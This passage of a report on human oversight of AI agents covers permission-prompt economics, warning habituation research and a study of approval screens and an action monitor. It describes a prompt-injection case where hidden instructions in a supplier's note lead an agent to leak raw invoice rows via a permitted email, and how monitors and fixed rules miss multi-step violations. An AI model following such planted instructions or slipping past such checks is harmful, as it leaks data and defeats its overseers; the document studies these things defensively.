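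In this example, which leaves out wrong refusals for now, an overseer earns $60 an hour and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A prompt that takes her 16.3 seconds costs 27.2 cents. If she catches 13.6% of harmful requests, the prompt is worth its cost only when the average harm from a harmful request exceeds $0.272 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136), or about $2,000. A more informative prompt takes about twice as long, 33.2 seconds, and costs 55.3 cents. But if it raises her catch rate more than fivefold, to 75.8%, it is worth its cost when the average harm exceeds about $730.

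| Time to answer | Catch rate | Break-even harm if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | Break-even harm if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 seconds | 13.6% | about $2,000 | about $200,000 |
| 33.2 seconds | 75.8% | about $730 | about $73,000 |
| 16.3 seconds | 45% | about $600 | about $60,000 |

These inputs come from different studies, so the results are only illustrative. Both times and the 75.8% come from an experiment on approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), while the 13.6% comes from separate work on fading attention. The table's third row instead uses the 45% of harmful requests that participants in the experiment caught with the 16.3-second prompt. At that rate, the quick prompt breaks even sooner than the slow one. The slow prompt is still better when the average harm is above about $915,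 because the extra harm it prevents is then worth more than the extra 17 seconds.

The base rate of harmful requests affects whether a prompt is worthwhile far more than the prompt's design does. If harmful requests are 100 times rarer, the break-even harm is 100 times larger. A team that doesn't know whether its base rate is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 can't tell whether a prompt about a possible $10,000 loss is worthwhile.

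The example also leaves out the time lost to interruptions and the drain on the overseer's compliance budget. If she needs a minute to find her place again after one prompt in three, that adds an average of 20 seconds to each prompt, and the first two thresholds at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 rise to about $4,400 and $1,200.

Wrong refusals could cost more than the reading time. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 8.3% of harmless requests with the quick prompt and 14.2% with the slower one. If each wrong refusal cost $5, that would add an average of 42 cents per quick prompt and 71 cents per slower one. But half the requests in the experiment were harmful, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Claude Code users who kept their permission prompts refused only about 3% of requests, including any they were right to refuse.

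### Reviewing everything an agent does

The rule shows how much effort it would take to follow advice to review everything an agent does. Claude Code's ask-every-time mode comes close to requiring such review. Zhong and colleagues found that some people turned on bypass mode because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Suppose a developer receives 200 requests a day and spends 33.2 seconds on each. Reviewing them takes an hour and 51 minutes a day and costs about $111. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, she will see one roughly every 500 working days. By then the reviews will have cost about $55,000, and she will have about a three-in-four chance of stopping the harmful request if she still reads as carefully as she did on the first day.

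The cost is harder to justify because the 200 requests aren't equally dangerous. Suppose 190 are small edits that would each cost $20 to fix if harmful, and the other 10 could each do $5,000 of damage. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a 55-cent review prevents an average of 1.5 cents of harm for each small edit and $3.79 for each dangerous request. Reviewing only the dangerous ones takes less than six minutes a day.

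Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lists sending every action to a reviewer as a mistake, because reviewers then approve everything without thinking. AWS recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one person's approval for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages sent outside the organisation.

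Even requests in AWS's middle category often fail the break-even test. An unwanted edit to a file may take five minutes, or $5, to undo. A 33.2-second review of such edits would be worthwhile only if about one edit in seven were harmful, and nobody would keep using an agent that bad. AWS lets a reviewer approve a narrowly defined operation once for all future uses, which removes some of these requests. It also lets agents read files without approval, which is less safe than it seems because an agent that has read a confidential file can leak it later through a permitted email.

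The simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assume that each prompt in a session makes the user more likely to approve the next one. Under that assumption, asking less often improves security only if the remaining prompts concern the actions that matter. A team therefore needs a way to recognise those actions before it removes any prompts.

### Sorting actions by severity and reversibility

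A team can sort actions into a few groups by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it, since estimating L separately for every command would be hopeless. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners already care about reversibility when they decide what to permit.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | Editing a file that has a saved history: let the agent proceed and review the result | Posting a routine message to colleagues: usually let it proceed within set limits |
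| **Large harm** | Changing the settings of a live website: ask first, or make sure someone checks soon afterwards | Emailing a customer list, paying a supplier, deleting the only copy of a database: ask with full information, or prevent the action altogether |

Reversibility can be included in the break-even rule. Let r be the chance that somebody notices the damage in time and repairs it, U the cost of the repair and H the full harm if nobody does. The average harm is then

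L = r × U + (1 − r) × H

Suppose an agent might delete a table of user accounts, and losing the table for good would cost $100,000. Without a backup, L is that full amount. A tested backup might give a 95% chance of restoring the table in two hours at a cost of $120, which would lower L to about $5,100. If one such request in 100,000 is harmful, the 33.2-second prompt is worth its cost only when there is no backup. Making a backup once can therefore replace a prompt that an overseer would otherwise have to answer every time.

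An action's group depends on both the command and where it runs. Deleting a folder in a disposable test environment does no harm, while the same command on a company's main server could stop its business. A backup can't reverse a leak, because outsiders who have seen a customer list will still know what was in it. An action that is easy to undo at first may also become permanent in practice if nobody checks the result for a month.

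Agents should not decide which group their own actions belong to. AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the final classification, because a malicious document could cause a language model to label a dangerous request as low-risk. *Approve What, Exactly?* likewise warns against skipping approval based on an agent's report of where a request came from.

Fixed rules can also fail when the danger comes from a combination of steps. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both approved, so a rule that checks only the final step would group the request with harmless ones.

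### Where the rule breaks down

The break-even rule works best for mistakes that happen often enough to count and cost little enough to absorb, and it becomes unreliable when harm is rare and catastrophic. For a possible loss of $10 million, the 33.2-second prompt breaks even if about one request in 14 million is harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, a team would have to observe about 41 million requests in a row without a harmful one. At 200 requests a day, that would take one developer more than 200,000 working days.

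Without such data, the answer depends on a guess. A cautious manager can justify a prompt for any action by imagining a large enough disaster, the worst-case reasoning that Herley criticised, while one in a hurry can assume a tiny base rate and remove every prompt. It is more honest to calculate the base rate at which the prompt would break even, then ask whether anyone has good reason to believe the real rate is lower.

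Averages are also a poor guide to losses that an organisation could not survive. A company can absorb a $100 mistake every week more easily than a single loss that bankrupts it, even if the two cost the same on average in the long run. Attackers can also choose which requests to send. If they learn that a team never reviews a certain kind of action, they will try to use it to cause damage, and the base rate for that group will rise.

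A prompt is not enough protection against a catastrophe, even when it easily passes the test. If one request in 100,000 would cause a $10 million loss, a prompt with a 75.8% catch rate costs 55 cents and prevents about $76 of expected harm per request, but leaves about $24. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce the share of harmful requests missed from about 24% to about 6% if the two made independent mistakes, but people who see the same misleading screen will probably make some of the same mistakes.

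For actions like these, limiting what the agent can do is better. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. An agent that reorganises a login module can work on a copy of the database and doesn't need a password that lets it delete the real one.

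## Writing requests that people can judge

Some requests will pass the break-even test even after a team has limited what its agents can reach. Whether the overseer catches the harmful ones then depends partly on what the prompt shows her. Researchers studying browser warnings faced a similar problem, and several used Wogalter's model, which splits a person's response into steps. The person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and care enough about the risk to act. A warning that fails at any step doesn't work, and fixing one step may not help with the next.

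### Warnings that interrupt

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) tested browser warnings on 60 people who thought they had joined a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap gadget through eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them an email that appeared to come from the shop and threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link, which led to a copy of the shop's login page. Depending on the browser, participants saw one of three warnings or none.

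| Warning | Participants | Followed a link | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, interrupting | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, interrupting | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, not interrupting | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The warning that did not interrupt was a small box that could take five seconds to appear. If a participant had already started typing, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten participants in this group missed it at least once, and the group did no better than people who had no warning. A permission prompt avoids this problem because the agent waits for an answer, but a line about a risky action in the agent's running log can be missed in the same way.

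Internet Explorer's interrupting warning did much worse than Firefox's, apparently because it looked familiar. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with four of the 20 Firefox users. Many had probably seen Internet Explorer's similar-looking certificate warning, which often appeared on sites they trusted, and so mistook a serious warning for a routine false alarm. Participants used the browser they already preferred, so differences between the people could explain part of the gap. Even so, it seems unwise for an AI agent's request to email a customer list to look the same as its request to run tests.

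Some participants did the right thing without understanding why. About a third of those who left the fake sites believed they had lost their orders, because they still thought the email was genuine. Two others closed the warning four or five times without reading it and concluded that the site was broken, but they were safe because closing the warning kept them off the site. Egelman and colleagues recommend designing warnings to fail safely in this way. Similarly, if someone closes an agent's prompt or presses a key by accident, the agent should not take the action.

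### Whether nearly everyone clicks through

In *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), the same research group then asked 100 people to look up information on websites and showed them a certificate warning along the way. According to the summary in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90% continued to their bank's site past the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% continued past a redesigned warning in Firefox 3. On a library site, where less was at stake, 95% continued in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3.

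Laboratory results like these gave users a reputation for ignoring every warning, but the laboratory setting may have made participants ignore more warnings than they normally would. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to browser warnings on their own computers. In the spring and early summer of 2013, they collected data on more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome from users who shared usage statistics with the browser makers. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through.

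| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings, and the common claim that nearly everyone clicks through is wrong for all six. The 90% click-through rate that Wang and colleagues gave for certificate warnings matches laboratory results for two old designs, but not field results for either browser. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from only 10,976 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions, whereas Chrome's comes from 16.7 million.

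These figures measure obedience, which isn't always the same as good judgement. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, so clicking through was almost always a mistake. Many certificate warnings were false alarms, so some people who continued past them were probably right to do so.

The gap between the two browsers also arose partly because Firefox saved an exception by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour. Agent logs have the same weakness, because a developer who approves one test command fifty times raises the approval rate without making fifty judgements. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users may therefore include many repeats.

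The placement of a browser's explanation seems to have affected users' decisions. Chrome described the specific fault in the main text, and users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox described the fault in a second dialog, where users confirmed at similar rates for every fault. The difference in Chrome may also have arisen because expired certificates surprise people more, since the site worked the last time they visited. But users rarely looked for hidden details. Chrome users opened the help text on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". Any fact an overseer needs for her decision should therefore be on the first screen.

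Asking "are you sure?" a second time is less useful than it sounds. Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, and about 85% of those who reached the last step went through with it. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then click as many times as they have to.

Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux offers no protection against phishing. Linux users are probably more technical on average, but the researchers didn't check this, and the pattern was reversed for Chrome's malware warning. Still, a company shouldn't assume that its developers will heed prompts better than other people do.

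### Obedience without understanding

Chrome's poor result with certificates led Google to redesign the warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, changed the words and the layout. The old text explained that the server had presented a certificate from an entity the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text was headed "Your connection is not private" and mentioned attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. By a standard readability formula, the reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". The researchers call this opinionated design because the layout makes one choice more prominent, even for people who don't read the text.

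They randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different warnings and measured how often people turned back.

| Text | Layout | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New | 58.3% |

The new wording alone added 1.2 percentage points, and the new layout added another 26. When Google released the full redesign to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the improvement.

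The redesign did far less for understanding. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 survey responses to the texts of different browsers' warnings, all shown in the same plain layout. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malicious software or having a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7% with the old one but no better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's site. Only 18% correctly chose bank statements with either text, and most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including the documents on their own computer. The researchers wrote that they had failed to achieve understanding, which they had wanted more than obedience.

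Agent designers can copy this layout only in some cases. Chrome could steer everyone towards leaving a suspicious page because leaving is safe and usually a minor inconvenience. Most of an agent's requests are harmless, and refusing one stops the overseer's own work. Highlighting "Refuse" on every prompt would make her more cautious and highlighting "Allow" would make her less so, but neither would help her tell good requests from bad. Steering makes sense when the software has a specific reason for suspicion, such as a recipient it has never seen before. Otherwise, neither button should stand out, and the content of the request has to guide her decision.

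### Noticing a request and understanding it

Early Android phones show how little people may learn from a request even when they look at it. Before installing an app, the user saw a page listing the permissions it requested, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install an app on their own phones.

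About 17% of participants in each study looked at the permissions list. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but skipped it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who skipped it said they used to read it, a sign of habituation.

Understanding was a separate problem. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many people had a partial idea. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app answered 30.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 18.6% for the rest. Some of this small advantage may come from what they already knew.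 Forcing everybody to look, as a permission prompt does, would therefore have solved only the problem of attention.

Some of the wording was misleading. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Among respondents who saw it, 35.3% correctly said the app could place calls, and 31.8% thought it could charge their credit card. Those who gave the credit card answer seem to have read the heading and guessed the rest. An agent prompt headed "Network access" invites the same kind of guess, because the heading covers both downloading a library and uploading a customer list.

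An overseer can't tell from even a clear label what the agent did before it made the request, such as what it put in a file it is asking to send. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as outputs and changes, and were less sure how agents used their data.

### Showing what led to the request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen could supply this missing history. Their main example is the agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file.

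In the study, published in November 2026, 80 unpaid volunteers reviewed requests on one of four screens. The first, a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one place. Twenty people used each screen, and each person made 12 decisions after two practice rounds. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

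| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Assembled consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the screen used the same facts to state the consequence. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated this second reduction at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The screen that stated the consequence may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe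 approvals, but it was probably about five seconds faster per decision.

Participants also refused more harmless requests as the screens became more detailed, so some of the drop in unsafe approvals may reflect greater caution. But people also seem to have judged the requests better, because unsafe approvals fell by about 31 points from the first screen to the last, while harmless approvals fell by only six and comprehension rose by nearly 25. Both screens that included the history scored much higher on a workload questionnaire than the conventional prompt did (43.0 for the assembled screen and 44.3 for the log, against 27.3).

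The catch rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, because harmful requests are much rarer and overseers have other things to do. Participants took a median of 16.3 seconds even with the plainest screen, whereas nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

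### Where the consequence comes from

An agent misled by hidden instructions can't be trusted to describe its own request. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a separate monitor, which records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects. When the agent creates a file, the monitor gives it the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it:

ancestry of new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ …

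The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's ancestry includes at least everything on the right, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices whatever the agent calls it. The rule is deliberately cautious and may link a file to an input even if the agent copied nothing from it. Before a risky action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and classes the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" rather than "allowed" when records are missing.

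In a separate test on 120 prepared violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also flagged five of 120 harmless cases. When some records were missing, it caught 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%. The volunteers never faced such errors, because every consequence they saw was correct. In real use, an overseer could approve a harmful request because the monitor missed the violation and the screen looked reassuring.

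The monitor can also block actions without consulting anyone. In 120 runs containing an attack, one agent did something forbidden in 52 runs without blocking, and in six when the monitor blocked every action it classed as a violation or unknown. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to seven. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor handle clear violations and sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

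### One request, rewritten

A conventional prompt for the invoice example might read: "The agent wants to send report.csv to the auditor. Allow?" The table shows it rewritten according to the paper's four principles. The wording and details are invented.

| Principle | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | Your instruction: "Send the external auditor summary totals only." |
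| Bind the approval to the exact action | Email report.csv (412 rows) to the external auditor, with no other recipients. |
| Compose the consequence | The agent built this file from raw invoice rows. Sending it would give the auditor those rows. |
| Keep every claim checkable | Step 3: selected raw invoice rows. Step 4: wrote them to report.csv. Open either step to see the record. |

Quoting the instruction word for word means the overseer doesn't have to remember something she may have typed an hour ago. The second line has to come from the monitor's record, and the software should request approval again if the agent changes the file or the recipient after she approves. Otherwise the agent could send a different email from the one she approved.

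The third line matters most, because it connects facts that the overseer would otherwise have to find in the log and connect herself. It doesn't call the email a violation, because the researchers wanted the screen to contain no more information than the log. A real product could add a verdict, though the overseer might then stop checking the facts behind it.

The fourth line lets her check the claim, but she may not use it. If overseers open the records as rarely as browser users opened technical details, the first three lines have to be enough for a decision. A single sentence may also be too short to explain a complicated history. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the assembled screen and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for such cases.

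The interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues suggest two additions. Permission systems should make clear whether an action is reversible, so this prompt could mention that nobody can recall the email once the auditor has it. They should also let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. With a single "Refuse" button, the agent might try to share the same rows through a link. With a second option, such as "Don't share raw invoice rows in any form", the overseer could tell the agent what they object to.

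The rewritten prompt is nearly six times as long as the original and takes longer to read, so a team should use it only for the few actions that still pass the break-even test at that length.

### Clearer screens and false confidence

A clearer account of an agent's work can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) studied ways to present the record of an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, one interface helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

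Hossain and colleagues' participants were better at knowing when they were right if they were given the log or the assembled consequence instead of the conventional prompt. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were correct. A lower score is better, and somebody who always says "50% sure" scores 0.25. The score was 0.210 with the conventional prompt, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the assembled consequence.

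The two findings may be compatible. The volunteers had good reason to trust the assembled screen, because its statements were always true and covered the fact that mattered. An interface that makes some errors easy to find may lead people to assume there are no others. To test whether the assembled screen has this effect, researchers would have to include wrong or incomplete statements and see whether reviewers notice. Hossain and colleagues call this a necessary next study.

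*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people overseeing agents, gives some reason to expect that overseers will have trouble judging requests. Participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. An overseer's confidence about a request is therefore weak evidence that she has judged it correctly.

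*Looks Fine to Me* concludes that people need help recognising when the evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. A request can provide some of that help by stating what nobody has checked. When the coding agent asks to send its new login module to the shared repository, reporting only that all 48 tests passed encourages the developer to approve. The agent can add that none of the tests covers password resets, which gives her something specific to check before she answers.

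## Keeping attention from fading with repetition

Giving the developer something specific to check in a prompt doesn't help if she has already stopped reading prompts. Writers on agents usually attribute this to approval fatigue, but the term covers at least four causes. She may be habituated, so that she barely notices a prompt she has seen many times. Her vigilance may have declined because she has been on watch too long. She may overlook a harmful request because such requests are rare and she no longer expects one. Or she may have decided, perhaps sensibly, that reading prompts isn't worth the effort. These causes look the same in an approval log but need different remedies. For example, changing how prompts look won't help if she has decided not to read them, and an hour's rest won't change how rarely harmful requests appear.

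### What repetition does to a warning

When people see something again, they unconsciously compare it with their memory of it, and the closer the match, the less attention they pay. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, observed this using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell much less with polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance.

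A single session can't show whether people recover overnight or whether the novelty of a changing warning wears off. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Participants rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. To distinguish habituation from fatigue, the researchers also mixed in pictures of ordinary software that participants had never seen before. Fatigue should weaken responses to these new pictures too, while habituation should weaken responses only to what participants had already seen.

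Attention fell within each day and from one day to the next. Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered after a night without warnings. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

Vance and colleagues then tested whether attention affected behaviour, using students' own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, each student visited an app store, which the researchers secretly ran, and installed and ranked three of ten apps. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or recording sound at any time, and the instructions said they could lose course credit for recommending too many apps that requested these permissions. One group always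 saw the permission list in the same design. For the other group, the design changed every time, and the researchers introduced four new variations every four days.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five warnings each weekday. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, students who saw the unchanging design refused 55%, and those who saw the changing one refused 76%.

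The researchers also modelled how each additional warning affected the odds of refusal, meaning the chance that a student refused a risky app divided by the chance that they installed it. Leaving aside the effect of rest, their estimates imply that

odds after n unchanging warnings = starting odds × e^(−0.027n)

odds after n changing warnings = starting odds × e^(−0.012n)

The odds therefore halved after about 26 unchanging warnings or about 58 changing ones. A developer who answers 60 prompts a day would pass both figures on her first day. But the students had nights and weekends to recover, so the exact rates will probably differ in an agent session.

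More than a third of the warnings concerned risky apps, so the students can't have stopped looking merely because danger was rare. But, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge, they may have learned that ignoring the warnings was harmless, since nothing bad ever happened to anyone who installed a risky app. This applied equally to both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them, though it could explain part of the fall in each. The students' task was also easier than an overseer's, because they had to spot one of four phrases they had memorised rather than work out whether an unfamiliar command was safe.

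Changing the appearance of prompts has drawbacks too. A team has to design the variations, and Anderson told BYU News, her university's news service, that the trick was to get people's attention "without being annoyed". A prompt with no fixed look may also be easier for malicious software to imitate. The benefit lasted throughout the three-week experiment, but even with the changing design, participants refused less often at the end than at the start, so a team should expect varied prompts to slow the decline without stopping it.

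### Prompts that resemble other prompts

People can be habituated to a new prompt if it looks like one they have seen before. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Users agreed more often when the dialog looked like an ordinary software licence. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made them less willing to agree, although social psychologists had found that polite requests have the opposite effect. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of licences had taught people that they must click "accept" to continue.

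The experiment measured what people clicked, not what they understood, so we can only infer that they accepted blindly. The inference is plausible because wording that should have encouraged agreement did the opposite. The result is another reason to make an agent's serious requests look different from its routine ones. This is easy to do, but more people will say no, including some who would have agreed after reading carefully. The experiment also doesn't show how long unusual wording would keep people thinking as they got used to it.

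Everyday notifications can cause habituation, just as licences can. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, and that this may happen even when people can consciously tell them apart. Giving warnings a different appearance reduced the problem, and so did requiring a different response. If a developer presses Enter to let her agent run tests, she should have to do something else to let it email a customer list. Otherwise she may approve the email out of habit before reading the request. The second action will become habitual too if the agent asks for it often.

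### Making people handle the key text

Some designers have tried to make it impossible to answer a dialog without looking at it. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked people to try online games, one of which seemed to need a Microsoft plugin. Some participants saw an installation dialog naming the publisher as "Microsoft", while others saw "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the letter "o".

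With the ordinary dialog, 61% of people installed the software when it came from the false publisher and 63% when it came from the real one. When people had to type the publisher's name before installing, the figures were 32% and 60%. Typing the name therefore helped people tell the false publisher from the real one, whereas a warning that merely scared them would have lowered both figures.

Of the 31 people who typed the false name and installed the software anyway, 23 could later pick that name out of a list, so they had read the dangerous detail. In pilot tests, people who read the detail and still installed the software often said their antivirus program would protect them. A design that forces attention can't correct a mistaken belief about what the detail means.

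Those participants saw the dialog only once. To test the designs under heavy repetition, the researchers asked other people to dismiss the same pop-up as many times as they could in five minutes. One line of the pop-up showed how many they had dismissed. After up to two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the ordinary design did so the first time the instruction appeared. Highlighting the line in yellow on black, which had worked quite well on people who saw it once, raised this only to 15%. Five designs that kept the "Yes" button inactive until people had waited or done something with the text did far better, at 43% to 73%, and the one that made people retype the line did best.

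A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied the number of repetitions. With the ordinary design, repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change to about a third. It had no such effect with the two designs that made people retype the text or sweep the mouse across it. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of the experiment and got a less encouraging result. The table shows the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time they saw it.

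| Times people had seen the dialog | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Mouse sweep, 2014 | Mouse sweep, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the replication, people also paid less attention to the mouse-sweep design as they repeated it, though after 20 repetitions it still worked more than twice as well as the ordinary one. Busse and colleagues suspect that the pool of paid online workers had changed since the original study, perhaps because many had taken part in other experiments. If so, experience with other dialogs may weaken a design's effect even on people who have never seen it.

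Forcing attention takes time. After 20 repetitions, people in the replication took a median of 4.7 seconds with the mouse sweep and 2.0 seconds without it. For a developer who sees 60 prompts a day, the sweep would add nearly three minutes, and retyping would add more. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues thought retyping might suit only decisions with especially severe consequences. An agent could, for example, require the overseer to type the recipient's address before sending a customer list. But the designer has to know in advance which detail matters. An overseer who typed the auditor's address would not have learned that the report contained raw invoice rows.

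All these experiments took minutes, so they can't show whether people would still read the text after months of retyping it. The repetition tests also didn't involve security, and the participants had no other work to do. An overseer who wants to get back to her code might find the extra step irritating enough to look for a way around it.

### Long watches and rare dangers

Attention can fade even when nothing on the screen has become familiar. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a laboratory experiment modelled on the work of wartime radar operators, who missed signals late in their shifts. Participants watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and had to respond when it occasionally took a double step. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

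Mackworth found that people kept up their early performance if they watched for half an hour at a time with rests in between, or if he told them each time whether they had caught the signal. During a rest, the work has to stop or somebody else has to take over. Feedback requires someone who knows the right answer, and usually nobody does when an agent makes a real request. Mackworth showed that these remedies worked over a session of a couple of hours, but he didn't follow people for weeks.

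Users can't miss a permission prompt the way Mackworth's subjects missed a double step on the dial, but they can overlook its contents. Mackworth's findings apply more directly to someone who monitors an agent's log as it works, which Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers rarely do. The findings would also apply to people whom a company paid to watch many agents all day.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are fresh. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as a security officer searches X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find.

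Making prompts more eye-catching does little to stop overseers from missing rare harmful requests, because they may look straight at a request and still expect it to be harmless. The remedy is to make targets more common. In later laboratory work by Wolfe and other researchers, short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Seeded tests could help overseers in a similar way. However, people who expect more targets also raise more false alarms, and laboratory sessions don't show how long the benefit would last in a job. Harmful agent requests may also be far rarer than one in a hundred, so rarity could increase misses more than it did in the 2005 experiment.

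### Deciding that reading isn't worth it

Someone who has answered hundreds of prompts without finding a problem may decide to stop reading them. Herley would call this a reasonable response to a demand that takes more effort than it is worth. If people have stopped by choice, they should start reading again when mistakes have consequences for them, whereas incentives should have much less effect on pure habituation.

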